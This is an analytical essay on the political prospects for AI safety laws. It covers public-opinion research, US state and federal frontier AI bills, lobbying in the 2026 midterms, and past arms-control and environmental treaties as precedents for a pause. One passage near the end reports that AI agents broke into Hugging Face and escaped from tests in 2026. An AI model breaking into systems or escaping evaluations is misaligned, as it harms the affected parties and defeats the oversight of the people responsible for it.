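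It also found that policy responds strongly to opinion, which can be true even when majorities don't get what they want. If every state adopted a policy once support reached 65%, the states with the most support would have the policy and the others wouldn't, so law would follow opinion closely. But in states where support was between 50% and 65%, the majority wouldn't get what it wanted. Each extra point of support therefore helps a campaigner, but a bare majority may not be nearly enough. Lax and Phillips found that law matches opinion more often on salient issues.

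Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, examined ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, only nine points better than random policymaking. A state that followed the majority on 18% of issues and chose at random on the rest would do equally well, since 0.18 + 0.82 ÷ 2 = 0.59. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators do somewhat better, voting with majority opinion 66% of the time, but most bills never reach them for a vote.

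### Whose opinion counts

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of federal policy. It covers 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each proposed change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also scored the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

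When all three groups' views were considered together, those of the affluent and of interest groups predicted the outcome, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.56. The coefficient for average citizens was 0.03. In a later post on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page restated the finding, writing that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

Other researchers dispute this. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to show that the statistical test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page have called some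 of the criticism sensible.

A less disputed result from the same data matters more for AI. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This can happen without any group secretly controlling policy, because the American system gives many people the power to block a bill.

Background checks for gun buyers show that even a policy with overwhelming public support can fail in Congress. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check their customers but exempts most private sellers. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans wanted to close that gap. A Senate proposal to cover gun shows and online sales won 54 votes to 46, six short of the 60 it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but neither passed the Senate. In 2022, Congress added checks on buyers under 21 but still didn't cover private sales generally.

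Some of the public support was also weaker than it looked. In a 2016 referendum in Maine, about 52% voted against background checks for private gun sales. Nevada approved a similar measure the same day by less than one percentage point. Voters who agree with a pollster's one-line description may change their minds after opponents campaign against the actual text.

Mandatory AI safety standards poll almost as well as gun background checks, and nobody has yet tested them in a referendum. One advantage is that the two parties' voters still largely agree about them. They may also lack an opposing bloc of voters as committed as gun owners, although the AI industry has plenty of money to oppose them.

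### What state legislatures removed

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the first major bill on the most capable AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome.

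Before the final vote, legislators cut a proposed regulator from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue over unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

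Newsom then commissioned an expert report, and Wiener returned in 2025 with the milder SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator but removed it before the final vote. Companies only have to disclose whether they used one.

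New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. An early version required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but the signed law has neither provision. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

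Illinois, by contrast, kept the requirement in its SB 315 that large developers undergo independent audits every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require this, with audits beginning in 2028. California moved in the same direction in September 2026 with two new laws. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The other law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

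| State bill | What legislators removed or weakened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | A new regulator, and some power to sue before harm occurs | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Compulsory outside evaluation | Law, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Law, 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Kept compulsory audits | Law, 2026 |

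CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed, while bills that matched what companies already did became law. Leading AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 and RAISE mostly made an existing promise enforceable. Enforceability matters when a company is tempted to break the promise, but passing these laws required little political will.

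The laws also cover few models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, although companies often keep their compute figures secret. California requires companies to write a document about training runs above that size, whereas the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit new runs a hundred times smaller.

An audit requirement was in the vetoed 2024 bill, was dropped from both 2025 laws, and became law in Illinois in 2026. This could be the start of a trend, or Illinois could just be unusual.

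### Attempts to override the states

While states were passing these laws, some members of Congress were trying to *pre-empt* them, or override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote shows strong opposition to having no rules for AI at all, which fits the polls, but it doesn't show overwhelming support for regulating AI or which rules senators would support. After a compromise collapsed the night before, even the moratorium's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it. Some senators wanted to protect state laws on child safety or on musicians' voices, and others objected to taking power from the states without putting any federal rules in place.

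Supporters of pre-emption tried again that winter through the defense bill, but Republicans dropped the measure. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Republican Senate leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 despite Trump's order.

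In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that offered federal rules for frontier models in exchange for a three-year pre-emption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

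On 23 July, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. It would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the bill would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

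Senators were discussing a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

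Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

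The two blocking powers differ greatly in who bears the burden of proof. In the Senate draft, the government acts and the company has to go to court. Anthropic's requires the government to first prove in court that a disaster is close, and officials may not have that evidence until it is too late.

Pre-emption makes a federal law easier to pass because companies would face one set of rules instead of fifty. But a weak federal law that pre-empted state laws could leave the country with less regulation than it has now. If Congress required only disclosure and overrode state laws that require more, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before any audits took place.

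The executive branch has sometimes moved faster than Congress. CSIS describes how Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself, led the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release. The order that followed in June 2026 made these reviews voluntary. But on 12 June the government also used its export-control powers, without needing a new law, to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Counting legislation therefore underestimates what a government could do in an emergency, though a president can withdraw an order as quickly as issue one.

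### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It is the American bill closest to a domestic version of a global halt. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

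*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the law could spend 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved. The United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

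The bill defines superintelligence broadly. It would cover a system that only matches people across many tasks, while most writers use the word for something much more capable. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Some current models could arguably fall under these terms, so companies would have a strong reason to fight the bill even if they had no plans to build superintelligence.

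Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) named Casar as a cosponsor and said it was unclear how much other support the bill would get. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that hadn't agreed on much milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

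The bill hasn't become law, and all unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has already turned to a narrower proposal. In November, he named a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The same month, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a moderate Democrat, sent a letter asking his party's leaders to consider such a ban (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

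### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to CSIS. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

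A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. It calls for outside evaluation, but lets a company skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe, or if the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Industry groups complained that the code went beyond the law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

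The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by requiring a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Although the Act had passed with a large majority, there was less political will to carry it out on time.

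Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. The rules are mainly about political content, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would limit AI because of a risk of takeover. But they do show that a government that wants to license AI can administer a licensing system.

### A ladder of stringency

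These laws and bills form a rough ladder, from telling the public what a company does to forbidding the company to do it.

| Rung | What the law requires | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Law in California, New York, Illinois and the EU |
| 2. Audits | Let independent experts check compliance | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
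| 3. Licensing | Get approval before release | **Highest rung enacted:** law in China, mainly to control content |
| 4. Compute limits | Stay below a cap on chips, data centres or training | Bills only |
| 5. Ban | Don't build AI beyond a set capability | Bills only |

The EU's power to have a model withdrawn falls between audits and licensing, because a company can release a model without permission but may later have to withdraw it. Excluding China's content rules, governments have therefore gone slightly past the second rung.

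The fourth rung includes the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), which proposed a stop to building data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. American export controls already limit a rival's compute, but no country appears to have capped its own companies' training runs.

Ordinary domestic regulation of AI can work with the first three rungs. Domestic pacing needs the fourth, because it dictates how companies spend their compute or when they stop improving their models. A verified slowdown needs the fourth in at least two countries at once, and a global halt needs the fifth nearly everywhere. The more protective strategies are therefore one or two rungs above anything a legislature has enacted for any reason.

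The rungs are not equally far apart, and a strict version of a low rung can be more demanding than a loose version of a high one. For example, a company might object less to a licence that officials grant automatically than to an auditor with full access to its code.

### How often bills become law

Most bills fail regardless of their subject. In the 2023–24 Congress, members introduced more than 15,000 bills and 274 became law, or less than 2%. This rate slightly understates how often proposals become law, because many bills duplicate each other and Congress often moves the text of one bill into another. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At the usual rate, perhaps one of them would become law even without any particular interest in AI.

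States pass more AI legislation. They adopted around 100 of the more than 1,000 AI measures introduced in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Frontier AI bills seem to do better still. Of six state bills that CSIS compared, three are law, one was vetoed and two were still pending in June 2026. But CSIS chose bills that had attracted attention, so its sample may overstate how often frontier AI bills pass.

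The 2% for Congress is far below the 43% that Gilens and Page found for very popular changes. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already in the news, and Gilens and Page count a change whichever bill brings it about. A federal audit requirement is popular, in the news and included in a bipartisan bill, so 43% over four years is a better starting point than 2%. For a ban on superintelligence, which has majority support only when the alternative is no regulation, a figure nearer 2% seems right until more members of Congress support it.

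### Lobbying, campaign money and the midterms

AI companies lobby directly and through trade associations. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The industry has spent far more than this on elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, which opposes strict state rules. But in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Safety-minded donors also fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that defends state AI laws. The industry is therefore divided, unlike on issues where every large company wants the same thing.

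Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By the morning after the vote, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and 73% of their spending in those races ($74.7 million of $103 million) had gone to the losing side. Nine days later, White (2026) found the same pattern in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* and pointed out that the groups' many victories had come in races they "were always going to win".

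*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI groups' largest bet of the general election failed in that state and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is probably too strong. Democrats took both houses of Congress and won Senate seats in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, so a group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly whatever its position on AI. It is also impossible to know how the same candidates would have done without the money.

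The 2026 midterms gave better evidence of how much AI mattered to voters than the polls before them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters can call several issues major factors without any of them changing their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger about data centres.

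Politicians and lobbyists seem to have noticed public opinion on AI. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were already changing their tactics before the midterms because of a backlash in both parties. After the vote, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter, Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" and suggested a special committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

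This shows two of Brinkerhoff's signs of political will, initiative from inside government and public commitments, but nobody has yet assigned money or staff. Schumer also made AI a priority as majority leader in 2023 and held a series of private meetings with executives and experts. Those meetings didn't lead to a major AI safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a centre for AI policy, consider the secrecy a serious mistake and want open hearings this time.

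Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need at least 11, along with two-thirds of the House. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and has resisted more oversight. Some Republicans disagree with him, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, who pressed leaders in both parties to hold a vote on a bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Getting four Republican senators to support audits seems achievable, but getting 11 to support anything stricter over the president's objection would probably require a change in the party's position.

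### What the legislative record leaves out

Legislators wrote most of these laws before they had seen much evidence of danger. SB 53 and RAISE date from 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Only the proposals from that summer and autumn were made while AI agents were escaping from tests and company leaders were asking for limits. These proposals go further up the ladder than the earlier laws, as one would expect if the events had changed minds, but none of the federal ones has passed. If the danger becomes more obvious, the record up to 2025 will be too pessimistic a guide to what legislators will support.

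A success rate of three bills out of six can also be too optimistic, because the people who draft bills leave out what they expect to lose. For example, almost nobody has asked a legislature to vote on a cap on training compute, so none has voted one down. The rate therefore applies to the kinds of bill that people thought worth introducing, and a harsher bill would face worse odds.

Counting a failed bill as a plain failure is also misleading. SB 1047's veto led to the report that shaped SB 53, and the same senator wrote both bills. Criticism of the Great American AI Act helped produce the FRONTIER Act, and Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, said this was the purpose of publishing a draft. Sanders and Casar's ban may also help later legislation, if it makes a ban on recursive self-improvement look moderate by comparison. But opponents can also learn how to organise from fighting a failed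 bill, and after SB 1047 the AI industry built a much larger political operation.

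## Past international agreements as precedents

A legislature can't bind a foreign rival, so a verified slowdown or a global halt would need an international agreement. Governments comply with most of the agreements they sign, but most of those agreements required much less than an AI treaty would.

### Why high compliance can mislead

By the 1990s, several scholars of international law had noticed that countries usually comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. They concluded that violations mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or social and economic upheaval, and that clearer rules, technical help and openness would reduce them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that high compliance often means a treaty required little. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely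 put much effort into one they expect to break.

The paper compares this to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and then counts no more wrong notes at its concerts than at those in a district that kept rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, each can deter cheating by threatening two periods of retaliation. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting, so the retaliation has to last longer, and beyond a cut of about 37% even permanent retaliation wouldn't deter it.

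By this standard, some famous arms treaties were shallow. The first American-Soviet missile agreement, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. The INF and START treaties required much deeper cuts, but Downs and colleagues suspect that they partly reflect the collapse of the Soviet system. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had no real enforcement, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

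The economist Scott Barrett describes a related trade-off between how much a treaty demands and how many states join. Suppose restraint costs a country 4.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If five countries show restraint, each gains 0.5. Their treaty holds because if one left, the other four would lose more than they gained and would stop too. A sixth member could leave and still benefit from the other five's restraint. If the benefit were 2 instead of 1, three members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the stable treaty would shrink to three even though each country's restraint would do more good. Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each, which reduces the reward for leaving.

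The trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how much it requires of them is less severe for AI than for climate change, because the United States and China have most of the compute and a treaty between them would cover most of the danger. Securing strict commitments is the harder problem. Even perfect compliance with a chip register would be weak evidence that governments would comply with a ban on training.

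### A game about pausing AI

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and restraint as a game between two self-interested states. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states pay a cost C. A state's expected payoff is

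P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own AI would be safe and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Pausing gives a safety level of 1 and racing gives 0.85, so a racer who wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Racing also improves the odds of winning. In the model's baseline, a state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins about 82% of the time.

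If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

Here s is the 0.85 for racing, and Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s) divided by σ, the uncertainty about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, the threshold rises to about 8.9.

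The payoffs to the state choosing the row, when C = 5, are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

In the situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each state wants to do what the other does, so two cautious governments could end up either both racing or both pausing. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

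By the same formula, at C = 5, pausing is the better bet if a government thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will pause. At C = 2, it has to be about 79% sure. Fear of catastrophe can therefore partly substitute for verification, and good verification can make a pause attractive to a government that is only mildly afraid.

If the rivals are unequal, and the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, then at C = 2 the leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does. The state that is behind prefers to race, because its best chance of overtaking comes while the leader pauses. It would join a pause only if C were above about 3.7. Sharing the benefits helps, since cutting W to 0.7 halves the first threshold for equal rivals, from 1.6 to 0.8.

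The model's "pause" is milder than a global halt. A state that pauses can still win, so someone always builds superintelligence eventually, and if both states pause, building it carries no risk. That resembles a very successful verified slowdown. A halt that might last for decades would keep both states from winning, so the payoffs would have to change. The paper also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although it acknowledges that a president facing an election might choose differently.

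Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and they cite open letters, polls, summits and new AI safety institutes. Most of these signs required little sacrifice from governments, and none required a government to give up a training run.

### Eight agreements compared

The count in the table starts in the year a government first formally proposed the basic deal. Some of these dates are debatable. For example, diplomats were discussing a ban on chemical weapons in 1968, but the United States did not submit a full draft until 1984.

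| Agreement | What it demanded | Who had to join | Verification | Proposal to entry into force | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International control of dangerous nuclear work, then an end to American bombs | The US and the Soviet Union above all | International inspectors | Proposed 1946, never adopted | – |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Most states never get the bomb, while five keep it and promise disarmament talks | The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Inspections in the states without bombs | 12 years (1958–1970) | Since 1970 |
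| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and 19 others | None | 7 years (1968–1975) | Since 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destroy all chemical weapons | 65 states | Inspections of stockpiles and chemical plants | 13 years (1984–1997) | Since 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | Halve, and later end, the use of ozone-destroying chemicals | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | 6 years (1983–1989) | Since 1989 |
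| INF Treaty | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The US and the Soviet Union | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | 7 years (1981–1988) | 31 years |
| New START | At most 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each | The US and Russia | Up to 18 inspections a year | 2 years (2009–2011) | 15 years, though Russia suspended it in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief | Iran and six powers | Continuous monitoring of key sites | 3 years (2013–2016) | 2 years, until the US left |

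Verification made a large difference to the two weapons bans. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention and then ran the largest secret germ-weapons programme ever, which outsiders understood only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The chemical convention, unlike the biological one, provides for inspections, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspections do not guarantee compliance, however, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

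Strong verification doesn't stop a new government from leaving a deal. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. The deal had never gone to the Senate for ratification, which made it easier both to adopt and to leave.

New START took only two years because it reused decades of work on definitions, inspections and data exchange from earlier treaties. The INF Treaty is a better guide to how long two rivals need when they have little earlier work to build on. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked for years, then moved fast once Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and wanted a deal. Diplomats and engineers can't control when such an opening comes, though they can prepare for it.

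### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect all other nuclear work. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

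The Soviet Union answered five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory and give up their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan without any way to check that Soviet scientists had stopped working on a bomb.

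The Soviets also expected a body with a Western majority to run the inspections and decide on punishments. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had little effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

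Historians still disagree about whether the plan could have succeeded on better terms. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to stop it for anything. If so, the plan failed because Moscow had almost no political will to accept it, and different terms would not have helped. Either way, a country that was behind refused to stop while the leader kept what it had learned.

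Countries negotiating an AI treaty would face the same question of who goes first. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives both the United States and China a veto, which avoids Baruch's mistake but weakens inspections.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Nordic governments proposed international limits in 1983. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol in Montreal to cut CFC use by half.

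Industry's position changed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought regulation for years, but by 1986 it expected American rules anyway and preferred limits that would also bind its foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more valuable as more countries joined. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. As the science became clearer and substitutes got cheaper, members replaced the original 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, credits it with eliminating 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

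Downs and colleagues count Montreal among the shallow treaties. They cite studies by Barrett and others which found that the protocol mostly wrote down cuts polluters were already willing to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This describes the 1987 text reasonably well, but members later accepted much larger cuts, and the trade ban and the fund gave them reasons to. A treaty can start shallow and deepen if governments design it for revision. Montreal is the best historical support for the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketch, from joint declarations to a halt.

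Violations of the Montreal Protocol were easy to detect because anyone with the right instruments can sample the atmosphere without asking permission. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The only comparable signs of AI training are the heat and electricity use of large data centres.

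### How well treaties work in general

Famous treaties are a biased sample, and the largest attempt to assess treaties in general had discouraging results. Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders that, for a synthesis published in 2022, his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team combined the results of the 82 better studies. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm.

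Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results; transparency, oversight and complaint procedures were not. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute the terms to keep every government's support. These findings support Downs and colleagues' argument, and they favour an AI deal that two governments write and can enforce over one that nearly 200 governments write by consensus.

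The synthesis provides less evidence about arms control between rivals because it left out treaties between only two countries, such as the INF Treaty and New START. "No measurable effect" can also reflect poor measurement, since researchers can't observe the wars and weapons programmes that a treaty prevented. Inspectors are still useful despite the finding about oversight, because governments can't punish a violation they haven't detected, and many arms treaties would never have been signed without inspections.

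### Which precedents to use

Estimates of an AI treaty's prospects depend on which past agreements it is compared with. Seven of the eight agreements in the table entered into force, but most of them are there because they succeeded. The rate falls to seven in eleven after adding three well-known failures: Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, the 1993 proposal to end production of nuclear material for bombs, and the 1996 nuclear test ban, which states signed but which never took effect. If the only fair comparison is a leader offering to give up a decisive new technology before its rival has it, the Baruch Plan is the only case, and the rate is zero in one.

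| Proposal | Encouraging precedent | Discouraging precedent | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Chemical Weapons Convention, Montreal Protocol | Baruch Plan | Whether leaders see superintelligence as a danger to themselves or as a decisive advantage |
| Verified slowdown | INF Treaty, New START | Iran nuclear deal | Whether both governments want it to outlast the leaders who signed it |
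| Chip-tracking accord | Inspections under the NPT | Biological Weapons Convention | Whether inspectors can count the chips and see what they are doing |

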